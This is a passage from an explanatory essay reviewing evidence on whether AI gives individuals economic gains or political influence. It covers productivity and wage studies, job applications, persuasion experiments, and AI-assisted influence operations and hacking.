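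These projects were also unusually easy to check. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, which did not depend on the language Bun was written in. Heumann's agents at first produced readable code that did the wrong things, and trying to rescue the first four weeks of work took longer than starting again would have. The project recovered when the team began comparing each rebuilt function with the original game byte by byte, which gave the agents an automatic test to work towards. A new marketing strategy or legal argument seldom has such a test, so extra agents produce more drafts that someone still has to judge.

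A large bill may simply reflect waste. Observer repeats an Axios report of a company that spent half a billion dollars after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude Code. That would pay for 25 million months of a $20 subscription, but the company seems unlikely to have received work worth nearly that much.

### What narrows the gap and what widens it

Competition quickly makes last year's abilities cheap. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, describes a cycle in which costs fall dramatically once an open model can do a task, while the best closed models move on to more valuable ones. In tests that Mozilla charted, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 at less than a fifth of the cost per test. Someone who needs only that level of ability has little reason to pay more.

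Lower prices do not by themselves change anyone's share of AI labour. If the price of a token halves, a person with $20 and a company with $120,000 can each buy twice as much as before, and the company still buys 6,000 times as much as the person. In a contest that depends on the ratio between the two sides' efforts, the person's chances stay the same. Their chances improve where only a limited amount of AI labour is useful. For example, a tenant disputing a deposit may need twenty pages of competent legal work, and a landlord who can buy a thousand pages gains little from the extra.

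80,000 Hours suggests that access could also widen if developers relied less on expensive training and more on giving models extra computation while they work. More companies might then be able to build frontier models, which would give customers more suppliers to choose from. But getting good answers would also depend more on how much computation each customer could afford.

The AI laboratories themselves probably have the largest advantages in both quality and quantity. Their staff can use models before release, and they do not pay the retail price for tokens. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* describes how seven Anthropic engineers built a new system for storing the company's code, a code review tool, and several related systems, and moved everyone over in five months. A comparable project at Google took a larger team more than four years, though it was harder in some respects. During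 those five months, the amount of code Anthropic added each day rose tenfold.

Work of this kind speeds up a laboratory's engineers, who then build the next model. This is an early, partial form of the feedback loop that worries 80,000 Hours. The laboratories also decide what to release, and Cotra would require them to sell any model they use internally.

### Whether a lag of a few months matters more over time

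The faster models improve, the further a four-month-old model can fall behind a new one in ability. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz estimated that Moonshot's model was about six months behind the best closed models, a shorter lag than before, but added that "the months are denser now". Cotra expects a lead to matter much more if AI greatly speeds up AI research, because a company a few months ahead could then have vastly more powerful AI than its competitors.

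A fixed lag in access to the newest models tends to matter more as progress speeds up, but only for work that older models cannot yet do well. A job applicant loses nothing by using a six-month-old model if it already writes an excellent covering letter. The lag matters most when only the first to succeed benefits. If two people are looking for the same security flaw and the one with the newer model finds and patches it in May, the other gains nothing from getting a model in September that could have found it.

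## Whether AI gives individuals an economic advantage

Having a good model and plenty of AI labour raises a person's income only if their output rises and they keep some of the extra value, instead of it all going to an employer, a customer or a rival who has made the same improvement. Economists have measured the effect on output many times, but they have studied how much of the value users keep much less often. So far there is little sign that the average user earns more.

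### Output on a single task

Much of the evidence on output comes from randomised trials, in which researchers give AI to a randomly chosen group and compare its work with that of a group without AI. In an early and influential trial, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) asked 444 professionals to write press releases and similar short documents, and gave some of the participants ChatGPT. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, by the economist Alex Imas (2026), summarises both trials and dozens of later studies, including three trials with nearly 5,000 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company.

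Two other studies are especially informative about who gains. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed customer-support agents while their employer gave an AI assistant to one group after another. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited Argentine adults with very different amounts of schooling, whereas most earlier studies looked at people in the same occupation.

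Some of these effects are reported in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread. A gain of 1 SD typically lifts an average performer above about 84 per cent of the original group.

| Study | People and task | Average effect of AI | Effect by starting skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 444 professionals, short writing tasks | Quality up about 0.45 SD, time down about 0.8 SD | Weaker writers gained more |
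| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants, tasks that suited GPT-4 | 12% more tasks, 25% faster, quality about 40% higher | 43% for weaker consultants, 17% for the top half |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | 5,172 support agents, customers' problems | 15% more problems solved per hour | About a third for novices, little for the best |
| Three company trials | Nearly 5,000 developers, everyday coding | 26% more completed tasks | Less experienced developers gained more |
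| Cruces and colleagues | 1,174 adults, a business problem | Large gains for both education groups | 1.24 SD with less education, 0.83 SD with more |

AI narrows the performance gap between workers when it gives weaker workers something the stronger ones already have. In their 2023 working paper, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond suggest that an AI assistant for customer support passed on the best agents' ways of handling customers. New agents could use on their first day what others had learned over months. The best agents had little to gain from suggestions that resembled their own habits, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

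In the Argentine trial, participants received an email from a fictional boss, reviewed several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. Without AI, the better-educated group scored 0.55 SD higher than the less-educated group. With an assistant built on GPT-4.1, the gap shrank to 0.14 SD, about a quarter of its size without AI. Less-educated participants with the assistant scored about 0.7 SD higher than better-educated participants without it, so the assistant mattered more than education on this task. That advantage disappears when the better-educated have the assistant too.

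Much of what people gain from AI on a task lasts only while they have access to it, and whether they keep any of the gain afterwards seems to depend on how they used it. Cruces and colleagues followed the task with questions that everyone answered unaided. Less-educated participants who had used AI did slightly better than those who hadn't, by 0.17 SD. The ones who did much better had both relied heavily on the assistant and kept working hard themselves. But *AI assistance reduces persistence and hurts independent performance*, which covers 1,222 people, reports that about ten minutes with AI left participants worse at solving problems alone and more likely to give up. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin also found harm in a trial where 52 software engineers learned a new programming library. Those with AI scored 50 per cent on a later quiz, against 67 per cent for those without.

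### Judgement across a whole job

Support agents do not choose which customer to help next, and the Argentine participants received a problem along with the relevant facts. Most well-paid jobs also involve deciding what to work on and whether an answer is good enough to act on. AI can make people nearly equal at carrying out a task while making differences in judgement more important.

The clearest evidence comes from a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* by Otis, Clarke and colleagues. Some owners could message a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp, and the others got an ordinary business guide. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. In the published version of the paper, owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10 per cent worse because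 of the adviser, while those whose businesses were doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent.

The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they carried out. Suppose a good suggestion raises profit by 5 per cent, a bad one lowers it by 5 per cent, and a chatbot gives two owners the same mixture. An owner who carries out three good suggestions and one bad one gains about 10 per cent, while an owner who carries out one good suggestion and three bad ones loses about 10 per cent. Neither would have made these changes without the chatbot, so the difference in their incomes results from using the same tool with different judgement.

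Dell'Acqua and colleagues had found something similar when they gave consultants a problem chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it than those without. Current models would probably solve that problem, but they still make mistakes that users have to notice.

In a tutoring trial in Sierra Leone, too, the strongest students gained most. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. If these effects continued for years, every student would learn more, but the gap between them would grow.

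The people who are good at using AI may not be those who were ahead before. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had participants teach themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. Those who gained from the model were skilled at getting useful answers out of it, discarding the bad ones and checking the rest. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained. Those who lacked that skill gained little, and some did worse than they would have with ordinary materials. When the researchers gave participants a map of the subject's main concepts, results became more even, which suggests that part of the difference comes from not knowing what to ask.

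Among software developers, junior ones gained more in the company trials, but Cruces and colleagues also cite a study of more than 160,000 developers in which the productivity gains went mainly to experienced ones. That study observed developers' ordinary work, so differences in whether and how they chose to use AI could affect the result. A trial removes some of those differences by assigning the tool.

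Agents should make judgement matter more, because they take over much of the execution. A novice with Sumner's budget could have used as many agents to rewrite Bun, but would have had more trouble choosing rules for them and noticing when they went wrong. Nearly all the trials above used chatbots or coding assistants that stopped after each answer, so they probably understate how much judgement matters when people use agents.

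### From output to pay

Large effects in a trial can become small savings over a working week. If writing takes up 10 per cent of someone's week and AI cuts the time for it by 30 per cent, they save 3 per cent of the week. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found an average time saving of 3 per cent among Danish chatbot users. The ILO's *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026), a review that includes surveys from seven countries, also reports that workers estimate they save a few per cent of their hours.

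Such estimates may be wrong. In early 2025, the evaluation group METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks, with AI allowed on some and forbidden on others. They were 19 per cent slower with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20 per cent faster. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, but there is no obvious reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

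Pay is easier to check, especially in Denmark, where the government records everyone's earnings and hours each month. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked those records to a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots seemed likely to affect, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers. Chatbot users earned more than non-users, but they already had before ChatGPT existed, according to RFBerlin's summary of the paper, so a simple comparison would have wrongly attributed that earlier pay gap to AI.

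The economists instead compared how much each group's pay changed:

effect = (users' pay after − users' pay before) − (non-users' pay after − non-users' pay before)

If users' earnings rose from 50,000 to 53,000 and non-users' from 45,000 to 48,000, the estimated effect would be zero because both groups gained 3,000, even though users still earned 5,000 more. The actual estimates were close to zero for earnings, hours and hourly wages, and precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's release. They were also close to zero for people who used chatbots daily and for those who said they had become much more productive.

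This is fairly strong evidence that chatbots gave their users no advantage in pay over non-users during those two years, because Humlum and Vestergaard compared the two groups in similar jobs. Most users (85 per cent) spent the time they saved on other work tasks, so employers apparently got more work for the same pay. However, the records stop in December 2024, before agents could take over long tasks.

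A few people earned more by changing occupation. Chatbot users were more likely to change, often moving into IT support or office work, which do not require formal qualifications. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. But on average, the extra time users spent working in a new occupation, compared with non-users, was only about 4 per cent of a full-time job. Multiplying the two figures gives an average gain of roughly half a per cent, too small for the study to detect. Some of those who switched would also have earned more without a chatbot.

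Later American studies compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning the share of their tasks that a language model could do or speed up. They do not measure whether particular workers used AI. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares occupations in industries such as finance and information before and after ChatGPT's release. By 2025, median hourly wages in highly exposed occupations (the 90th percentile of exposure) had fallen by 4.9 per cent relative to slightly exposed ones (the 10th percentile). Wages for newly created positions had fallen by 10.8 per cent by 2026. Workers in exposed occupations also moved directly to other employers less often, which suggests that they had fewer good offers to bargain with.

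The fall was about 7.5 per cent in junior positions and 3.2 per cent in middle ones, with no clear change in senior ones. If AI mainly gave novices the skills of experienced workers, one might expect larger falls in senior positions, since senior staff would lose the premium they earn for knowing more. One possible explanation, offered by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, is that AI replaces the codified knowledge people learn from textbooks, which is most of what junior employees have, while making the tacit knowledge that comes from experience more useful.

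In payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, while the number in other occupations rose by about 10 per cent. The first group is therefore about 19 per cent smaller than if it had kept pace with the second (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). There is no such gap among older workers. The shortfall comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where they use it to assist with tasks, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.

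The two American studies disagree about wages. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen find that employers have adjusted employment rather than base pay, while Azar and colleagues find lower wages and no detectable change in employment. The first study follows a fixed set of firms in all industries and the second covers only knowledge-intensive industries, but this may not fully explain the disagreement. Both find that the most junior workers are doing worse.

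It is less certain that AI is the cause. Humlum and Vestergaard also found fewer young workers in exposed Danish occupations, but firms that encouraged chatbot use had cut back no more than firms that didn't. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, dates the American fall in hiring to immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised around it. Some firms may have hired less because they expected to do so later. The interest-rate rises of 2022 and 2023 are another possible cause, though Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen point out that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

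### Applying for work when most applicants use AI

Applications per job opening rose from 116 in 2022 to 244 in 2025, according to figures from the hiring platform Greenhouse in Black Enterprise's *Your AI-Generated Resume Could Be Hurting Your Job Search* (2026). Greenhouse also reports that 65 per cent of candidates use AI at some point in the hiring process. At another recruiting firm, Ashby, recruiters now handle about 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021, according to Axios (2026). AI is probably not the only cause of the increase, since people also apply for more jobs when work is hard to find.

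A job applicant who now writes twenty letters in an evening instead of four can still gain an advantage. Suppose all applicants for a post are equally good and each opening leads to one hire.

| Situation | Applications per opening | Letters per evening | Evenings per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 116 | 4 | 29 |
| 2025, without AI | 244 | 4 | 61 |
| 2025, with AI | 244 | 20 | 12 |
| Everyone writes five times as many | 580 | 20 | 29 |

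The third applicant benefits because the total number of applications has only about doubled. If everyone sent five times as many applications, each applicant would be back to 29 evenings, and employers would have five times as much to read.

Employers also change how they select applicants. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), recruiters said they first adopted generative AI because applicants were using it to apply for jobs more easily. Some had come to distrust applications that matched the job description too closely. *AI use in CVs and interviews challenges recruiters' efforts to assess candidates* (2026) reports that in Britain, the energy company EDF closed its graduate scheme early after 12,000 people applied in three weeks, and that it now relies on skills tests and video interviews to limit misuse of AI.

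The best evidence on whether better letters help applicants comes from Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs, such as building a website, with a price and a short letter. Tailoring a letter to a particular job used to take some effort, so employers could learn something about the bidder from it. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) estimates that before language models, a letter one standard deviation more tailored to the job raised a bidder's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Tailored letters also predicted who would complete the job successfully. After language models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted success.

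In April 2023 the site gave members on certain paid plans a button that wrote a tailored letter for them. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) compared bidders with and without access across more than five million bids. Access made letters more tailored, especially for people who had previously written generic ones. It also seemed to raise a bidder's chance of hearing back from the employer by about 5 per cent, though that estimate is fragile. Total interviews and hires did not change, so any extra replies for some bidders must have come at the expense of others.

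The advantage soon wore off. The link between a tailored letter and a reply weakened within a month of the launch and fell by 52 per cent over the whole period, even for letters that people had written themselves. In the contest formula, this amounts to lowering the power *m* on letter-writing towards zero, where everybody's chances are equal however good their letters are. Employers gave more weight to a bidder's reputation score, which reflects past work on the site and which the bidder could not generate. The link between this score and replies rose by 22 per cent.

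Who gains from this depends on what else employers can see. Galdin and Silbert modelled the same market with letters that carry no information and little else about a bidder that reveals ability. In this model, employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Average wages fall by 5 per cent because bidders have to compete on price. Where employers can fall back on track records, established workers benefit and talented newcomers lose their best way of standing out. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, reach a similar result in theory. As applicants differ more in how well they can polish their materials, the best hiring rule moves towards using only qualifications and work history. They suggest admitting the best-qualified applicants directly and keeping a second route, based on written answers, for some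 of the others.

*Labor market signals* (2026) describes two field experiments with cover letters outside online platforms. AI improved weaker applicants' letters the most, but these applicants got no more interviews, because the improvements were in standard passages that recruiters hardly consider. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI valued a good human-written letter more highly.

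Judgement still helps a little here too. Most bidders on Freelancer.com sent the AI-written letter with few changes or none. When Cui and colleagues compared letters by the same person, the ones edited for longer won offers noticeably more often. But bidders may have spent longer on letters for jobs that suited them, which they would have been more likely to win anyway.

### One-person and very small companies

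Employees may receive little of the value AI adds to their work, but self-employed people keep whatever their customers pay. AI also lets founders run a company with fewer staff than it used to need. The Bun and *Modern Warfare 2* projects needed few people, though neither shows what customers would have paid for the results.

The best-known success is Base44, a service that builds apps from written descriptions. TechCrunch reported in June 2025 that Wix, a website-building company, had bought it for $80 million about six months after its launch. Its founder, Maor Shlomo, owned all of it, and it had made a profit of $189,000 in May. Base44 had eight employees by the time of the sale, although people often describe it as a one-person company. It was also selling AI tools during a rush to buy them, so Shlomo's success is weak evidence about the prospects of someone using AI to run a bakery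 or an accountancy practice.

Counts of new businesses are also weak evidence of whether AI gives individuals an economic advantage. The US Census Bureau recorded about 3.5 million business applications in 2019 and 5.4 million in 2021, so the large increase came before ChatGPT was released. An application is only a request for a tax number, and many of the businesses never hire anyone.

Freelancers are one-person businesses, and most win little work. AI can help them write bids faster, but that does not create more customers. Cui and colleagues studied two popular categories on Freelancer.com, web programming and internet marketing, over eight months of 2023. Nearly 283,000 people placed about 20 bids each and won 0.11 jobs each on average, so at least 89 per cent of them must have won nothing in those categories.

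Publishing shows what can happen when AI makes a product easier to produce. In a study summarised by Imas, Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that the number of new books released tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. Much of the decline came from new authors, while those who had published before language models kept producing better work. Quality rose among each category's top 1,000 monthly releases but not among the top 100. If readers bought the same number of books as before, the average new title would sell at most a third as many copies. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that readers could eventually gain 25 to 50 per cent in value from the wider choice, so customers may benefit more from easier production than most producers do.

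A small company does better if it has something rivals can't generate with AI, such as loyal customers, a licence or unusual knowledge of a trade. The Kenyan results fit this, since the owners who gained were already running good businesses. AI makes it easier for anyone to start a company, but so far the evidence suggests the profits go disproportionately to people who already had an advantage.

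### Criminal gain

Criminals can also use AI to make money, without having to persuade an employer or customer to pay them. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. AI made existing methods faster, cheaper and more persistent. Cheaper attempts can make more victims worth attacking, even if no single attempt is more likely to succeed. The agency counted attacks, not proceeds, so its account does not show how much anyone earned. It also said that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks, so attackers gain mainly from organisations with weak defences.

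## Whether individuals use AI to gain influence

Employers on Freelancer.com soon learned to discount covering letters that a chatbot could have written. Someone who uses AI to sway a town council, an electorate or a profession faces the same problem with a larger audience. AI gives people influence only if they want it, if AI makes them better at persuading or organising others, if their message reaches an audience, and if rivals with similar tools do not cancel the effect. Large experiments on persuasion have produced striking results, but there is much less evidence on the other three conditions.

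### What people ask chatbots for

Very little of what people type into ChatGPT looks like a bid for influence. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of conversations. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the same three topics still led in August 2026, when more than a billion people were using ChatGPT. Making and analysing images and other media was growing fastest, but accounted for only 7.8 per cent of messages. David Deming, one of Chatterji's co-authors, also compared messages with a US government list of work activities. He told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that even among sales staff, the most common activity was making decisions and solving problems, ahead of "selling or influencing others".

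These categories describe the help people want but give little indication of why they want it. A resident fighting a new road might ask how the planning committee reaches decisions, then ask for a letter of objection, then for a poster. Those requests would count as seeking information, writing and multimedia. OpenAI also divides messages into asking, doing and expressing, and *Signals individual data* (2026) defines expressing as airing views or feelings without wanting information or action. Complaining to ChatGPT about the council would count as expressing, even though it influences nobody. Deming's sales staff, on the other hand, may well have been solving the problem of how to win over a customer.

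The figures also leave out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so they miss campaign offices and people who run agents. If one user in 10,000 wanted to sway public opinion, that would be 100,000 people, but far too small a share to show up in a chart of topics. The data make it unlikely that ordinary users have taken up campaigning in large numbers, but they don't show how many people want to campaign or whether AI has increased that number.

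### How well AI persuades

In the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In an average condition, the final ratings of people whom a model tried to persuade differed by 9.4 points from those of a control group.

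Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that the same model had written. This result is not settled, because *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear benefit from interaction. The two studies agree more closely on tailoring messages to the individual, which many people fear most. Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from it, and Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of less than half a point.

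Someone with no special resources can make a model considerably more persuasive by giving it a good instruction. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Training a model with ten times as much compute added only about 1.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also took an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, had it draft at least twelve replies at every turn, and let a second model choose the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 to 9 points, matching a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

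That method is harder to copy than it sounds. The model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how far each person changed their mind. A lone campaigner has no such records, though a large political party or a chatbot company could collect them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether AI could beat people who are good at persuasion. It compared AI with several groups, all working by text message on the same kind of task.

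| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. No individual did better than AI by more than chance would explain.

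AI seems to have won mainly because it was faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, AI only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

If these results carried over to real campaigns, AI would help weak persuaders most. An ordinary person who handed the conversation to AI would have nearly three times the effect they had alone, and an elite debater about one and a half times. Both would be equally persuasive, since AI would be doing the talking. This resembles the levelling that Karpathy expected, though it would give nobody an advantage when speaking at a public meeting or canvassing door to door.

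Elections are a harder test of AI persuasion than policy questions, because many voters have already chosen a candidate. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, had people talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. Before the 2024 US election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were around 10 points. The US shifts may have been smaller because Americans had already heard so much about both candidates. Even so, the effects were larger than those usually found for video advertisements.

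A change of opinion does not always lead to action. *AI out-persuades expert humans* also reports a test in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI can also get people to sign petitions, but that conversations packed with information, which change opinions best, were less effective at getting people to act.

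### How long the effect lasts and how much of it is true

Part of AI's persuasive effect lasts for weeks. In the 2025 British experiments, about 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third remained after slightly longer. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted 2,782 people from their newer experiments, most of whom had taken part about ten months earlier. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When people got another chance to donate four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

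A lasting effect of 2 points from one conversation is still remarkable, but it would give a person little lasting influence. Someone who wants neighbours to keep supporting a cause would have to talk to them repeatedly, or just before they vote.

AI also becomes less accurate when it is pushed hardest to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model check 466,769 claims from the 2025 conversations, and validated its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78 per cent under other instructions to 62 per cent when it was told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Persuasion depends partly on the number of claims, and a model that makes more claims gets more of them wrong. Falsehood itself does not seem to persuade people, because telling a model to make things up did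 not make it more persuasive.

In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied. Someone posting anonymously has little to lose from making such claims. But if a parish councillor's chatbot tells voters a string of falsehoods, opponents will check them, and the councillor's name is attached to the result. The experiments paired strangers, so they could not measure how being caught would affect someone whose audience knows them.

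### Paid participants and people who can look away

The people in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. Nature Asia (2025) notes that Lin's participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign. Participants in the 2025 British experiments could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet they typically stayed for seven, which suggests that many enjoyed the conversation. But they had already sat down to do a survey, whereas someone who receives an unexpected message from a local campaign can delete it immediately.

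The average effect on a whole population is roughly

average shift = share of people who pay attention × shift in each of them

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the number of people who see a piece of digital content varies far more than its power to persuade each of them. Suppose, for example, that 1 per cent of a town's voters agree to a long conversation with a campaigner's chatbot, and that it moves each of them by 13 points. The average shift across the town is 0.13 points. A leaflet that moves its readers by only 1 point produces an average shift of 0.4 points if 40 per cent of voters read it, about three times the chatbot's effect.

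The cost of finding an audience also shrinks AI's advantage. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates by simulation that AI could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A person with $1,000 to spend would persuade 14 to 21 voters instead of 10, and those 4 to 11 extra voters might decide a very close parish election. The paper also concludes that campaigns can expand traditional methods much more easily, because they can get so few people to talk with a chatbot.

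### What spread in the Russian and Iranian campaigns

State and commercial operations show what happens when people try to persuade an audience that has not agreed to listen. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two such campaigns, one from Russia aimed at Latin America and one from Iran mostly about its war with the United States. OpenAI rates influence campaigns from 1 to 6 by how far they spread, and few get above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). Some parts of each campaign did much better than others.

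| What the operators did | What followed |
|---|---|
| Posed as an education authority in Peru | At least one school held an event featuring Stepan Bandera, a divisive Ukrainian nationalist, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted |
| Released fake audio of a Bolivian water company employee | The government issued a denial |
| Offered articles to editors under seven invented journalists' names | About a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 articles, with few reactions from readers |
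| Posted batches of AI-written comments on social media | Few people liked, viewed or answered them |

The deceptions that spread furthest used someone else's audience or authority. Peruvian schools obeyed what looked like an order from a higher authority. The invented journalists had no readers of their own, but one outlet that accepted their work had nearly two million Facebook followers, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The comments relied on their content alone. OpenAI rated the commenting a 2 and the planted articles a 4, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*.

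AI did help the Russian and Iranian influence campaigns that OpenAI caught. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said in KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write English good enough for legitimate outlets. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly for office work, such as reports to their superiors, in which they sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. People in Latin America, who apparently did not know who employed them, wrote most of the material for the Russians' fake research centre themselves. OpenAI thought both campaigns closely resembled those from before generative AI.

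A story can get a high rating by reaching new audiences or drawing a response from officials, even if it changes no one's mind. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) accepts that AI can make such campaigns larger and better, but considers their effect on public opinion an open question.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described another operation, a sham research institute that listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. Several of the experts had never agreed to appear, including some from the Council on Foreign Relations, which published *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. Of 36 articles that OpenAI examined, 34 were copies of other people's work. The institute's posts drew few views, though related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

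The second was a commercial operation. Global Voices' *Anthropic exposes AI operation that DRC journalists never knew existed* (2026) reports that a French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites on the conflict in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Anthropic found at least 318 articles, an average of between four and five per site. A fact-checker in Kinshasa said that his team had not grasped the scale of the operation until Anthropic exposed it. This may be because the sites blended in well, or because hardly anyone read them.

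These operations had staff, budgets and sometimes years to build false identities. If they struggled to find an audience, an individual working alone with a chatbot and without those resources will probably struggle too. Individuals do have one advantage, because most of them have nothing to hide. A campaigner who writes under her own name can keep the same account for years, and people in her town may already know and trust her.

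### How cheap output crowds a channel

Honest users can also crowd each other out. Scientists post new papers on arXiv before formal review, and for a young researcher this is one of the easiest ways to reach a whole field. In October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance.

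The limit restrains prolific authors more than it restrains the total number of submissions. A researcher who could write one paper a month unaided and ten with AI can now post only two, so AI doubles the number they post instead of multiplying it by ten. But anyone who used to post one paper a year can still post twenty-four. Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, as *Times Higher Education* reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026).

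The number of papers has doubled, so if scientists spend as long reading as before, the average paper gets half as much attention. They have to choose what to read, and a familiar name or a well-known university is a quick guide. A newcomer can therefore produce more than ever and still become harder to notice, much as newcomers on Freelancer.com lost ground to bidders with a track record.

Gatekeepers can also ask others to vouch for a work. arXiv had earlier begun to rely on outside peer review for review articles and position papers in computer science, according to The Decoder. A similar archive for the social sciences went further and stopped taking most new papers about AI for 90 days. These rules protect readers but make it harder for an unknown person to be heard on the quality of their writing alone.

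### People acting on their own

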